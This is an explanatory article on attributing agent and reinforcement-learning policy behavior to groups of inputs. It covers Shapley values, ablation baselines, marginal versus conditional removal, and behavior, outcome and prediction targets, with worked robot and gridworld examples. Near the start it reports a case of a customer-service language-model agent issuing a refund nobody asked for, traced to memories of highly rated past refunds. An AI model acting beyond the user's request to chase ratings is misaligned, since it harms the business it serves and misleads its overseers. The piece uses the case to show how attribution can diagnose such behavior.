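# Attributing agent behavior to meaningful groups of inputs

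## What it means to attribute behavior to groups of inputs

An attribution method scores how much each part of a model's input contributed to something the model did. The parts can be as small as one pixel or one number. In group attribution, they are units a person can name, such as a pedestrian in a camera image, a set of related sensor readings or a message in a conversation.

People want such scores because they can rarely tell from an action alone what it was based on. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent built on a language model. A user asks for an update on a delayed shipment, and the agent issues a refund. Nothing has crashed and the customer may well be pleased, so a search for errors would not flag the refund. Scoring the parts of the agent's input traces the refund to a stored memory of earlier refunds that had earned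 high ratings.

### Agents, features and partitions

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its environment and acts on it. Its policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action or, more often, into a probability for each possible action. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns this rule from numerical rewards. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) treats the state of the environment as a list of features, such as the velocity of an autonomous vehicle, and attributes the agent's behavior to them. For a language-model agent, the policy is the language model, and its input is the interaction history, which consists of the user's request, tool results, and the agent's earlier steps.

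A raw feature is the smallest unit of input the model receives, such as a pixel in an image or a token (a word or fragment of a word) in a text. Single pixels mean little to a reader, so one attraction of a structured observation is that it reaches the policy already divided into parts with known meanings. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) trained agents for Atari games using a set of objects, each with a type, a position and a velocity, instead of the screen image. The numbers that describe one object then form an obvious unit to score. These units still need careful names. Derstroff and colleagues also tried measuring positions from the player's own object, such as the paddle in Pong. The numbers for the ball then change whenever the paddle moves, so a unit labelled "ball" carries information about both.

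A group is a set of raw features that a method scores as one unit. A partition assigns every raw feature to exactly one group. Some partitions group features by the source of the data. *IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) studies a robot-arm policy with four inputs: a third-person camera, a wrist camera, readings of the robot's own body state and a written instruction. It also divides each input by phase of the task, so the wrist camera early in a movement and the wrist camera late in it are separate groups. In 25 of 30 tasks, the dominant input changed between phases, which one score per input for the whole task could not have shown.

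Features that correlate strongly can also be grouped together, which *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) suggests as an alternative to grouping features by practical meaning. For agents that act from images, the groups can be detected objects. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reproduces two maps of the same moment in Ms. Pac-Man, when the agent moves right. One map shades single pixels. The other shades whole objects, and in it the character and the pills on the path to the right stand out. For text, Qian and colleagues split an agent's history into user messages, thoughts, tool calls, observations and memories, and then split the highest-scoring of these into sentences.

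Jullum and colleagues write that there is no gold standard for grouping features, and they suggest that explaining the same prediction under several groupings may help.

### What makes a score right

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines attribution narrowly, as splitting a single prediction into one contribution per feature. Attribution in this sense describes how the model responds to its input, so a high score for a pedestrian's speed does not show what would happen on the street if pedestrians walked more slowly.

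Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution matches how the model's output depends on its input. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) uses nearly the same definition for explanations of single outputs, namely how accurately the explanation represents the model's behavior for a particular input. A faithful attribution can look absurd. For example, if a robot brakes partly because of the time of day, the clock should get a substantial score, even if an engineer would find a score of zero more reassuring.

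Attribution methods disagree often enough to matter in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace much of the disagreement to assumptions that users seldom see, and they say every attribution method makes such assumptions.

### The value function and the Shapley value

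Any score for a part's contribution is based on comparing the output with that part to the output without it. The value function $v(S)$ is the output measured when only the features in the set $S$ are available to the model. If $N$ is the set of all features, $v(N)$ is the output for the complete input, and $v(\emptyset)$ is the starting point, with no features available. A policy computes an output only for a complete observation, so for any smaller set someone has to choose what replaces the missing features. According to Sarpong and Commey, the definition of the value function is often the most consequential choice in this family of methods.

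The Shapley value turns $v$ into one score per feature. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the early 1950s for cooperative games, in which players produce something jointly and then have to share it. Beechey and colleagues illustrate it with a parliament of 100 seats, where parties A and B hold 49 seats each, party C holds 2, and a motion needs a simple majority. No party can pass a motion alone, but any two can. The parties can join a coalition one at a time in six possible orders. In each order, the party that joins second turns a losing coalition into a winning one and earns a credit of 1. Each party comes second in two of the six orders, so its average credit, which is its Shapley value, is 1/3. Party C therefore has as much voting power as A or B.

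With features as the players the procedure is the same. Take every order in which the $M$ features could become available, note how much $v$ changes when feature $i$ arrives, and average over the orders. Whenever the same set $S$ has arrived before $i$, the change is the same, and collecting those orders gives the usual formula:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

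Here $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$, and the fraction is the share of all $M!$ orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the whole change in output.
- Symmetry: two features get the same score if they add the same amount to every set that contains neither of them.
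- Null player: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- Linearity: if an output is a weighted sum of two other outputs, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

The null-player property does not follow from the other three alone, although Beechey and colleagues describe it as a consequence of them. A rule that splits the total equally among all players satisfies the other three but still gives a share to a player who contributed nothing.

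### Why score groups at all

The first reason people usually give for grouping features is that it reduces computation. The sum for one feature has $2^{M-1}$ terms, and a full set of scores requires computing $v$ for all $2^M$ sets of features. Jullum and colleagues put the practical limit at one or two dozen features. With $G$ groups as the players, the number of sets falls to $2^G$. For 50 features in five groups, there are 32 sets instead of about $10^{15}$.

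For agents, each of those evaluations can itself take a lot of work. Beechey and Şimşek (2025) point out in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* that every value is an average over the states the agent might be in, so the work needed for an exact answer grows with the number of sets times the number of states. Kim and Park have the robot attempt the task again for each set they evaluate.

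Approximation can also reduce the computation. Beechey and Şimşek train a neural network to predict the Shapley values of single features, and other researchers average over a random sample of feature sets. Jullum and colleagues object that the sample must grow exponentially with the number of features for the scores to stay accurate. Kim and Park both group and approximate, sampling 128 random orders of the groups. When a good approximation is available, saving computation is a weak reason to group inputs.

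Legibility is the better argument for grouping inputs, because faster computers would not remove the problem. Suppose ten thermometers carry the same reading, and the output rises by 10 as soon as any one of them is available. Whatever order the inputs are added in, only the first thermometer changes the output, so the ten share the credit equally and each gets a score of 1. An unrelated reading that adds 2 on its own ranks above every thermometer, although temperature matters five times as much. Jullum and colleagues describe this effect for strongly dependent features in general, whose joint contribution is split into many small values that a reader can recombine only by knowing how the features depend on each other. *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025) argues for scoring sets directly for the same reason, using synonyms in a text and collinear sensors as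 examples.

Retraining a model can also change the ranking of collinear features, which carry overlapping information because they rise and fall together. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can at once be faithful to the model, stable under retraining, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair. In the paper's example of a credit model, income ranks as the top driver after roughly half of the retrainings and the debt-to-income ratio after the other half. Giving the two features a single joint score avoids this instability but no longer distinguishes between them.

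Jullum and colleagues explain a car-insurance model that predicts from 23 features whether a customer will make a claim. They sort the features into personal information, track record and car information, so the reader gets three numbers instead of one for each feature. One customer is a 37-year-old father with a recent claim, a revoked licence and ten points on his driving record, and his track record raises the predicted probability substantially. Jullum and colleagues concede that grouping may hide a single feature that somebody cares about, but they think the benefits far outweigh this risk when there are many features.

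### A robot that brakes

An invented example shows how the arithmetic works. A delivery robot has to decide whether to brake, and its policy receives six raw features: the pedestrian's position $p$, the pedestrian's speed $s$, the robot's own speed $o$, the wetness of the ground $w$, the time on the camera's clock $c$ and the brightness of the image $b$.

The measured output is the log-odds of braking, the natural logarithm of the probability of braking divided by the probability of not braking. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, and log-odds of 6 mean a probability of about 99.8 percent. The value function is

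$$v(S) = 6\,[\,p, s, o, w \text{ all in } S\,] + 2\,[\,c \text{ in } S\,] - 2\,[\,b \text{ in } S\,]$$

where a bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it does not. With nothing available $v$ is 0, and with everything available it is $6 + 2 - 2 = 6$.

The first term is an interaction, a part of the output that depends on several features together and can't be attributed to any one of them. To predict a collision, one needs to know where the pedestrian is, how fast the pedestrian and the robot are moving, and how far the robot will slide. Knowing only three of these four facts doesn't help predict the collision.

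Because of this interaction, the simplest way of scoring, which is to remove one feature from the complete input and record the drop in output, does not work. Removing any one of $p$, $s$, $o$ or $w$ lowers the output by 6. Together with 2 for the clock and $-2$ for the brightness, the scores add up to 24, four times the output for the complete input. Adding a single feature to an empty input instead gives scores that are too low, since each of those four features then scores 0.

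The Shapley values follow from the four properties. By linearity, we can score each term of $v$ separately. In the first term, $c$ and $b$ are null players, so they score 0. The players $p$, $s$, $o$ and $w$ are interchangeable, so by symmetry their scores are equal. By efficiency those scores add up to 6, so each is 1.5. The second term depends only on $c$ and gives it a score of 2, and the third gives $b$ a score of $-2$.

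Averaging over orders gives the same result. Adding $p$ raises the output by 6 only if $s$, $o$ and $w$ are already present. Four sets in the formula meet that condition: $\{s,o,w\}$ alone, with $c$, with $b$, and with both. Their weights are 1/60, 1/30, 1/30 and 1/6, which sum to 1/4, the probability that $p$ comes last among $p$, $s$, $o$ and $w$. The average contribution of $p$ is therefore 6/4 = 1.5.

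| Raw feature | Group in the default partition | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian position $p$ | Pedestrian | 1.5 |
| Pedestrian speed $s$ | Pedestrian | 1.5 |
| Own speed $o$ | Vehicle | 1.5 |
| Ground wetness $w$ | Ground | 1.5 |
| Camera clock $c$ | Camera | 2 |
| Image brightness $b$ | Camera | −2 |

The clock has the highest score of the six features, even though it should not affect the decision to brake. It outranks the pedestrian's position because credit for the interaction is split among four features, while the clock's credit is not split. An engineer who saw this list would probably ask about the clock first.

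The default partition is the one most people would draw: Pedestrian $\{p,s\}$, Vehicle $\{o\}$, Ground $\{w\}$ and Camera $\{c,b\}$. It reduces the number of sets from 64 to 16 and the number of scores from six to four. A group's score need not equal the sum of its members' scores.

It is not yet clear whether those four scores are faithful to the policy. The 6 points of log-odds come from an interaction among three groups, and *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* proves that interactions between groups make explanation methods disagree, and faithfulness metrics too. Shanklin and colleagues show that accepted faithfulness tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so the evidence has to include a reason why the chosen test fits the purpose.

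We also need evidence to determine whether a partition can hide something the agent uses. How finely people divide an input can matter a lot. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) reports that changing the width of age brackets moved age by as many as 20 places in an importance ranking based on Shapley values. The robot's Camera group contains one feature that scores 2 and another that scores −2. Could someone who saw only a single score for the whole Camera group still find out that the clock affects the braking?

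## How a group of inputs is removed from an agent's observation

To find out what the delivery robot would do without the pedestrian, an engineer has to run its policy on an observation that no longer describes the pedestrian. This is ablation: removing or replacing part of the input and measuring how the output changes. Ablating a group takes four steps:

1. Choose the group. Here it is Pedestrian, the readings for position and speed.
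2. Choose a baseline, the values that go in place of the group's own.
3. Run the policy on the altered observation. If the baseline is random, repeat this with many draws and average the outputs.
4. Compare the result with the output for the original observation.

The value function in the robot example is consistent with a harmless baseline in which the pedestrian is far away and standing still, the robot is parked, the ground is dry, and the clock and brightness have neutral values. Any one of the first four conditions removes the reason for braking, so replacing the Pedestrian group with its baseline values lowers the log-odds of braking from 6 to 0.

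*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods by three independent choices: how to remove features, which output to measure, and how to turn the results into scores. It also requires that the output no longer depend on a removed feature's original value. Blurring part of an image does not meet this requirement, because a blurred mountain is still recognizable as a mountain.

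### What to put in the group's place

Each baseline answers a different question about the policy.

| Baseline | What the policy receives | Question answered |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 for every reading in the group | What would the policy do if these readings were 0? |
| Average | The mean of each reading over recorded observations | What difference does it make that these readings are not average? |
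| Background color | The object's pixels, painted like their surroundings | What would the policy do if the object were not visible? |
| Independent sample | The group's readings from a randomly chosen record | What would the policy do, on average, if the group said nothing about the current scene? |
| Conditional sample | The group's readings from records that match the current scene in everything else | What does the group add to what the other inputs already reveal? |
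| Deletion of text | A shorter text | What would the policy do if this passage were not in its context? |

Zero is rarely a neutral replacement. If the robot measures positions from its own location, setting a pedestrian's position to 0 puts the pedestrian on top of the robot, which might make it brake harder. Using the average position can also mislead, because if pedestrians walk on the left and right pavements, their average position is the middle of the road. And if a reading already equals its average, replacing it alone changes nothing, so it gets a score of zero however heavily the policy relies on it.

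*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differ in what replaces an absent feature. The zero baseline did best on a test that removes features in order of importance, while the average baseline did poorly on both stability and selectivity. No version was best on every measure. People who reviewed cases using these explanations, including professional fraud analysts, became more confident in their decisions, but no version made them more accurate.

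Sampling replacement values avoids relying on a single arbitrary one. One can draw all of a group's readings from the same record or draw each from a different record. Using the same record keeps a pedestrian's position and speed consistent with each other, while using different records can produce a pedestrian sprinting where people only stand and wait.

Only text can be deleted without a replacement, because a language model accepts inputs of any length. However, the messages after the deleted passage remain, and some of them may be replies to it.

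One can also avoid the problem by training a model to handle missing inputs, or a separate model for every set of features. Covert and colleagues point out that the separate models' predictions do not come from the original model. For an agent, this would mean explaining one policy's behavior by observing other policies.

### Whole objects and half-objects

Replacing individual features can produce inconsistent observations. If an engineer replaces the pedestrian's position but keeps the speed, the policy receives a distant pedestrian with the speed of a nearby one. In an image, replacing individual pixels can leave half a car. Removing whole groups avoids this. In the robot example, it rules out the 48 sets of features that split the Pedestrian group, the Camera group or both.

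Contradictions between groups remain. If the robot has already begun to slow down for a pedestrian, its speed reading still reflects that pedestrian after the pedestrian is removed from the observation.

Removing a whole object also changes more of the input at once than removing one of its features, so the result can be further from anything in the policy's training data. A policy trained on crowded pavements may have no training examples of an empty one, so its output on an empty pavement depends on how it extrapolates as well as on how it uses pedestrians. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) calls this distortion missingness bias. To reduce it, the paper tests calibrating a classifier on inputs from which each feature has been dropped with probability 1/2. Explanations of the calibrated classifiers identified the important features more accurately.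 These explanations apply to the calibrated classifiers, but an agent in use may be running an uncalibrated one.

### Marginal and conditional removal

The two sampling rules in the table have standard names. Marginal removal draws the absent features without regard to the features that remain, and conditional removal draws them from the distribution they have given those features. Let $f$ be the measured output, $x$ the current observation, $X$ a randomly drawn record and $\bar S$ the features outside $S$. Then

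$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

If the features in $S$ are independent of the rest, the two values are equal. Otherwise they can differ greatly. Suppose rain darkens the robot's camera image. When the wetness reading is removed, conditional removal mostly fills in wet readings, because most records with an equally dark image come from rainy days. The output hardly changes, even though the policy relies on the reading. Marginal removal fills in dry readings as often as the ground is dry in general, so the log-odds of braking fall.

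*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses a linear model to show how marginal and conditional removal affect Shapley values. The model is $f(x) = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, each feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and the input to explain is $(1, 1, 1)$. Marginal removal gives scores of 1, 2 and 3, whatever the correlations. Now let $x_2$ and $x_3$ follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, so that knowing $x_2 = 1$ makes the expected value of $x_3$ equal to $\rho$. Under conditional removal, feature 2 contributes $2 + 3\rho$ if it is added before feature 3 and $2 - 2\rho$ if it is added after. Its average contribution is therefore $2 + \rho/2$, and feature 3's is $3 - \rho/2$ by the same calculation. As $\rho$ approaches 1, both scores approach 2.5, even though the coefficients are still 2 and 3.

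Conditional removal can give credit to a feature the model does not use. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Marginal removal gave body mass index a score of zero, while conditional removal gave it some of the credit because it correlates with the model's inputs. Chen and colleagues see this as useful for detecting when a model depends on a sensitive attribute through correlated features, even after someone has excluded the attribute itself.

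They conclude that neither rule is right in general, and that the choice depends on whether the goal is to explain the model or the data. To illustrate the first case, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set the top-ranked features to their averages one after another. The marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk far more. This result is nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal score is exactly the change in output when that feature moves from its average to its actual value. But real applicants cannot change their income without also changing everything that depends on it.

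For the second case, Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick a few features from each correlated set. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal scores. Some of that advantage came from the lasso. When they instead fitted an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, the marginal scores also spread credit over those genes.

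Someone who asks why an agent acted as it did usually wants to know about the policy, which favors marginal removal. But marginal removal runs the policy on combinations of inputs that never occur. Conditional removal avoids these combinations only as far as the conditional distribution can be estimated. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) uses a simple estimate that finds the training inputs closest to the current one on the remaining features and copies their values for the removed features. When there are many features, few training inputs are close. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes that conditional scores inherit the errors of the estimate, and according to *RelShap* (2026), these errors can include dependencies that do not exist in the data.

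### Credit that comes from observed context

Even a perfect estimate of the conditional distribution can mislead people who read the scores as statements about the world. The example of Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, is a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The measured glucose is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U,$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, $Y$ is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 if not, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Fifteen percent of patients have diabetes, and the breakfast has no influence on whether they do.

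The Shapley value of $C$ is nevertheless negative for large breakfasts. $C$ is uninformative about diabetes on its own but highly informative once the glucose reading is known, because a large breakfast explains a high reading without diabetes. For a reading of 135, the equation implies a probability of diabetes above 99 percent after 20 grams of carbohydrate and below 1 percent after 100 grams. A variable with two causes, like glucose here, is called a collider, and observing it creates an association between its causes called collider bias.

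Martin and Haufe propose to treat the context as an intervention. In place of the usual contribution of a feature $X_j$ to a set $S$, their cc-Shapley value averages

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, \mathrm{do}(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(S)],$$

where $\mathrm{do}(S)$ means setting the features in $S$ from outside and thereby cutting them off from their causes. A glucose level that someone has set by hand is not evidence of diabetes or of breakfast, so the score for $C$ is exactly zero. The glucose reading keeps the benefit of knowing what the patient ate.

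In a second simulated example, ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index appear to lower the risk of diabetes, but cc-Shapley values reversed the sign. Martin and Haufe also sampled 3,000 random linear systems. When a second feature was mainly a collider, observing it shifted the first feature's coefficient away from its value without context, but intervening on it did not. Computing cc-Shapley values requires a causal graph, which people seldom have, and two fitted models for every feature and every context. The method also assumes that each variable has the same meaning throughout the data, which is not true of pixels.

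A model that predicts diabetes well has to subtract the effect of breakfast from the glucose reading, so a negative score for a large breakfast describes that model correctly. Martin and Haufe still count the score as spurious, because they want to explain the disease rather than the output of a given model.

### Stability, and what grouping does for it

Marginal scores have a weakness of their own, which Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, analyze mathematically. They ask whether two models that make nearly the same predictions also get nearly the same explanations. Write $\lVert f_1 - f_2 \rVert$ for the root-mean-square difference between two models' outputs on real data. For conditional Shapley values $\phi_i$, they prove that

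$$\lVert \phi_i(f_1) - \phi_i(f_2) \rVert \le \lVert f_1 - f_2 \rVert,$$

so the explanations can never differ by more than the predictions do. Marginal scores obey no such bound in general, because they also depend on what the models do with hybrid inputs, which combine some features of one record with the remaining features of another.

Two near-copies of the same signal show the problem. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ both equal $z$ plus a little noise, let $x_3$ be independent of them, and consider the models

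$$f_\alpha(x) = (1+\alpha)\,x_1 + (1-\alpha)\,x_2 + x_3, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

On real data, the models all predict almost the same thing. The marginal scores of the first two features are $(1+\alpha)x_1$ and $(1-\alpha)x_2$, so the second feature gets as much credit as the first when $\alpha = 0$ and none when $\alpha = 1$. As the noise shrinks to zero, the models' predictions converge but their explanations remain different, which is the sense in which marginal explanations can be discontinuous.

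Miroshnikov and colleagues give conditions for the failure. If hybrid inputs can fall where real data never do, models that agree on all real data may get different marginal scores, and the score is not even a well-defined function of the predictions. Where it is well defined, it can still be unstable. This happens if, for some pair of features $i$ and $j$, the quantity

$$\frac{P(X_i \in A)\,P(X_j \in B)}{P(X_i \in A,\; X_j \in B)}\,\bigl[P(X_i \in A) + P(X_j \in B)\bigr]$$

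has no upper limit as $A$ and $B$ range over sets of values that do occur together. The fraction compares how often a combination would occur if the two features were independent with how often it really occurs. It is large for combinations that are common among hybrids and rare in the data.

Grouping removes the instability if the groups are independent. The remaining groups then carry no information about the absent ones, so drawing the absent groups marginally or conditionally gives the same distribution. Marginal group scores therefore satisfy the same bound as conditional ones. In the example, the group $\{x_1, x_2\}$ gets $(1+\alpha)x_1 + (1-\alpha)x_2$, which is close to $2z$ for every $\alpha$. The argument requires drawing all absent features together from one record. If the groups are weakly dependent, the two kinds of score are approximately equal.

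Miroshnikov and colleagues tested this on simulated data with two strongly dependent features and a third, independent one. The true output depended only on the second and third features. They trained two models of different types on the same 25,000 samples, and the models' predictions differed by 0.09. One model did not use the first feature and the other relied on it heavily, so the marginal scores of the first two features differed between the models by 0.181 and 0.186. When those two features were grouped, the difference fell to 0.052.

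In a second experiment, they trained five models of one type on data with different amounts of noise and compared each with the true function. The model trained without noise in the dependent features had the largest gap. Its predictions were off by 0.069 and its score for the first feature by 0.674, but its score for the group by only 0.038.

The effect was weaker on real data. For two models of credit-card default with 20 features, group scores again differed less between the models than individual scores did. The total difference in scores fell to about the difference in predictions only with a coarse partition into six groups. Miroshnikov and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to milder dependence between the features and to the similarity of the two models.

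The theorem favors independent groups, but groups that people can name are often dependent. The robot's Ground and Camera groups, for example, depend on each other whenever rain darkens the image. Some of the instability also reflects real differences between models. In the first experiment, one model relied on a feature that the other ignored, and someone worried about a broken sensor would want to know which model relied on it.

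### Leaving one group out, or adding one alone

The two simple rules that failed for the robot's single features can also score groups. Leave-one-group-out gives a group $g$ the score $v(N) - v(N \setminus g)$, and add-one-alone gives it $v(g) - v(\emptyset)$.

| Group | Leave one group out | Add one group alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 6 − 0 = 6 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Vehicle | 6 − 0 = 6 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
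| Ground | 6 − 0 = 6 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Camera | 6 − 6 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

As with single features, the interaction makes the first column add up to 18 and the second to 0, when both should add up to 6. Camera scores 0 in both columns because the clock's 2 and the brightness's −2 cancel.

Adding each feature on its own cannot introduce collider bias, because it involves no observed context. Martin and Haufe still reject it as a complete measure because it misses interactions.

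Leaving groups out fails in the opposite situation, when two groups carry the same signal. Suppose a second robot detects pedestrians with a radar and a laser scanner that always agree, and its policy adds 6 to the log-odds of braking if either sensor reports someone. Pedestrians are rare, so a randomly drawn reading almost always reports nobody. With a pedestrian ahead, removing either sensor alone changes nothing because the other still reports the pedestrian. Both sensors score 0, although removing them together lowers the output by 6. Adding each one alone gives each a score of 6, which overstates their total effect but shows that both matter. Testing every pair of groups would expose this case but miss a signal with three copies.

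If the same robot instead has a policy that reads only the radar, marginal leave-one-group-out gives the radar a score of about 6 and the laser scanner 0, which distinguishes this policy from the earlier one. Conditional removal gives both sensors 0 under both policies, because it can always restore the missing reading from the other sensor. No conditional score can distinguish the policies, because they behave identically on every observation that actually occurs. The bound that Miroshnikov and colleagues proved for conditional Shapley values rests on the same fact. Putting both sensors into one group gives that group a score of about 6 for either policy and either kind of removal, but does not show which sensor the policy reads.

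## Which quantity is explained: an action, a return or a value estimate

All the robot's scores so far concern the log-odds of braking at a single moment. For a classifier there would be little else to explain, because it only outputs a label. An agent's action also changes what it observes next and what rewards it collects, so an engineer could ask whether the pedestrian readings made the robot brake, whether they helped it complete its deliveries without hitting anyone, or whether they changed its estimate of how well the trip would go. The same readings can score high on one of these questions and zero on another.

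Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, developed a framework that keeps these questions apart. Its name is SVERL, short for Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning. Beechey and colleagues extended it in 2025 and distinguish three targets:

- Behavior: the probability that the policy chooses a particular action in the current state.
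- Outcome: the expected return, which is the total reward the agent collects from the current state onward, averaged over chance. Later rewards may count for less.
- Prediction: an estimate of that return, made by the agent or by an observer. Many learning algorithms train such an estimate and use it to improve the policy.

Reinforcement learning textbooks use "value function" for the expected return from each state. Here it means, as before, the output $v(S)$ when only the features in $S$ are available.

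### Three value functions

All three targets need a rule for what happens when the agent has only some of its features. Let $\pi(a \mid x)$ be the probability of action $a$ in state $x$, and let $x_S$ be the values of the features in $S$. Among all the moments when the agent observes those values, let $p^\pi(x' \mid x_S)$ be the share it spends in state $x'$. SVERL averages the policy over the states compatible with the visible features:

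$$\pi_S(a \mid x) = \sum_{x'} p^\pi(x' \mid x_S)\,\pi(a \mid x').$$

This is conditional removal applied to a policy. Beechey and colleagues prove that no other policy restricted to the features in $S$ comes closer to the original action probabilities in mean squared error. The three value functions are then

$$v_{\text{behavior}}(S) = \pi_S(a \mid x),$$

$$v_{\text{outcome}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[G \mid \text{start in } x,\ \text{follow } \pi_S \text{ in } x \text{ and } \pi \text{ elsewhere}\bigr],$$

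$$v_{\text{prediction}}(S) = \sum_{x'} p^\pi(x' \mid x_S)\,\hat V(x'),$$

where $G$ is the return and $\hat V$ is the estimate of it. The Shapley formula applies to each of them unchanged. Only the outcome function asks what would happen if the agent really acted on less information.

One of their examples shows how much the targets can differ. An autonomous vehicle passes two junctions, each with a sign. The first sign points right and reads 10 miles, and the second points left and reads 2 miles. The vehicle follows both signs. It loses 1 point for each turn and earns 10 for reaching the destination, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would lead to an equally short route, but turning right at the second would take the vehicle off the map and end the trip with a return of −1.

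| Target | Junction | $v$ with nothing visible | $v$ with either or both features visible | Score of direction | Score of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior (the turn taken) | First | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Behavior (the turn taken) | Second | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outcome | First | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Outcome | Second | 4 | 9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Prediction | First | 8.5 | 8 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
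| Prediction | Second | 8.5 | 9 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With nothing visible, the vehicle is equally likely to be at either junction, so it turns left or right with equal probability. At the first junction, the sign determines which way the vehicle turns but doesn't affect its return, because both routes are equally long. At the second, a random turn earns 9 or −1, which averages to 4. The prediction scores are negative at the first junction because the sign shows that the destination is still far away.

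Conditional removal gives direction and distance equal credit, although the vehicle follows only the arrow, because either one is enough to identify the junction.

### What a value estimate cannot explain

Some researchers had already applied Shapley values directly to an agent's value estimate, for example in emergency control of power grids. Beechey and colleagues argue that the resulting scores explain the estimate's predictions rather than the agent's performance. The estimate predicts the return of an agent that observes every feature. Hiding a feature from the estimate does not hide it from the agent, so the scores don't reflect the mistakes the agent would make without that feature.

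Their demonstration uses a grid of two columns and two rows, with a goal above each column. Every move costs 1 point and reaching a goal earns 10, so going north is best everywhere. The estimated return of going north is 8 from the lower squares and 9 from the upper ones. This estimate is an action value, the kind of output that many saliency methods for Atari agents measure. With nothing visible, the estimate is the average, 8.5. In a lower square, revealing the row changes the estimate to 8, whether or not the column is already visible, so the row scores −0.5 and the column scores 0. But the agent would go north whatever it observed, and its return from a lower square is always 8, so the row and column both have outcome scores of zero.

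In tic-tac-toe, an input can affect the outcome without affecting the value prediction. An agent that plays optimally against a perfect opponent always draws, so the correct prediction is 0 in every position and every square gets a prediction score of zero. But when the opponent threatens to complete a line, the opponent's two marks get the highest outcome scores, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block.

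Prediction scores can still be informative. In a dice game from Beechey and colleagues, the agent can re-roll either of two dice to try to reach a total of at least 10. A die's prediction score was negative exactly when the best policy re-rolled it. Someone who suspects that a prediction depends on the wrong input should also score the prediction itself.

Behavior scores also do not measure how much an input contributes to performance. In another grid, the column contributed more than the row to the probability of the best action, yet both contributed equally to the return. Knowing the column also made the worst action more likely. A score for one action's probability does not show which other actions gain or lose probability in exchange, and those actions can differ greatly in how much they reduce the return.

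### One step, one state or a whole episode

An outcome score also depends on how long the agent goes without the features. For $v_{\text{outcome}}$, the agent lacks them whenever it is in state $x$ and has them in every other state. Beechey and colleagues call the resulting scores local. In their global version, the agent lacks the features in every state, so it follows $\pi_S$ for the whole episode.

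A five-state grid from the 2025 paper illustrates the difference. State 1 is at the lower left, state 2 is to its right, and states 3 and 4 lie above state 2 on the way to the goal. The agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. The policy moves the agent east in state 1 and north everywhere else. The agent loses 1 point for each move, even if the move is impossible and leaves it in place, and earns 10 points for reaching the goal.

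The agent spends 1/7 of its moves in state 1 and 2/7 in each of states 2, 3 and 4. The averaged policy with nothing visible therefore goes north with probability 6/7 and east with probability 1/7. The agent cannot go north from state 1, so it needs seven attempts on average to leave. The table gives returns and Shapley values for an agent starting in state 1. The middle column reproduces the published returns, and the other two columns follow from the same rules.

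| | Withheld for one move | Withheld on every visit to state 1 (local) | Withheld all episode (global) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return, nothing visible | 5.14 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Return, only row visible | 5.33 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Return, only column visible | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Return, both visible | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Score of column | 0.76 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Score of row | 0.10 | 2 | 2 |

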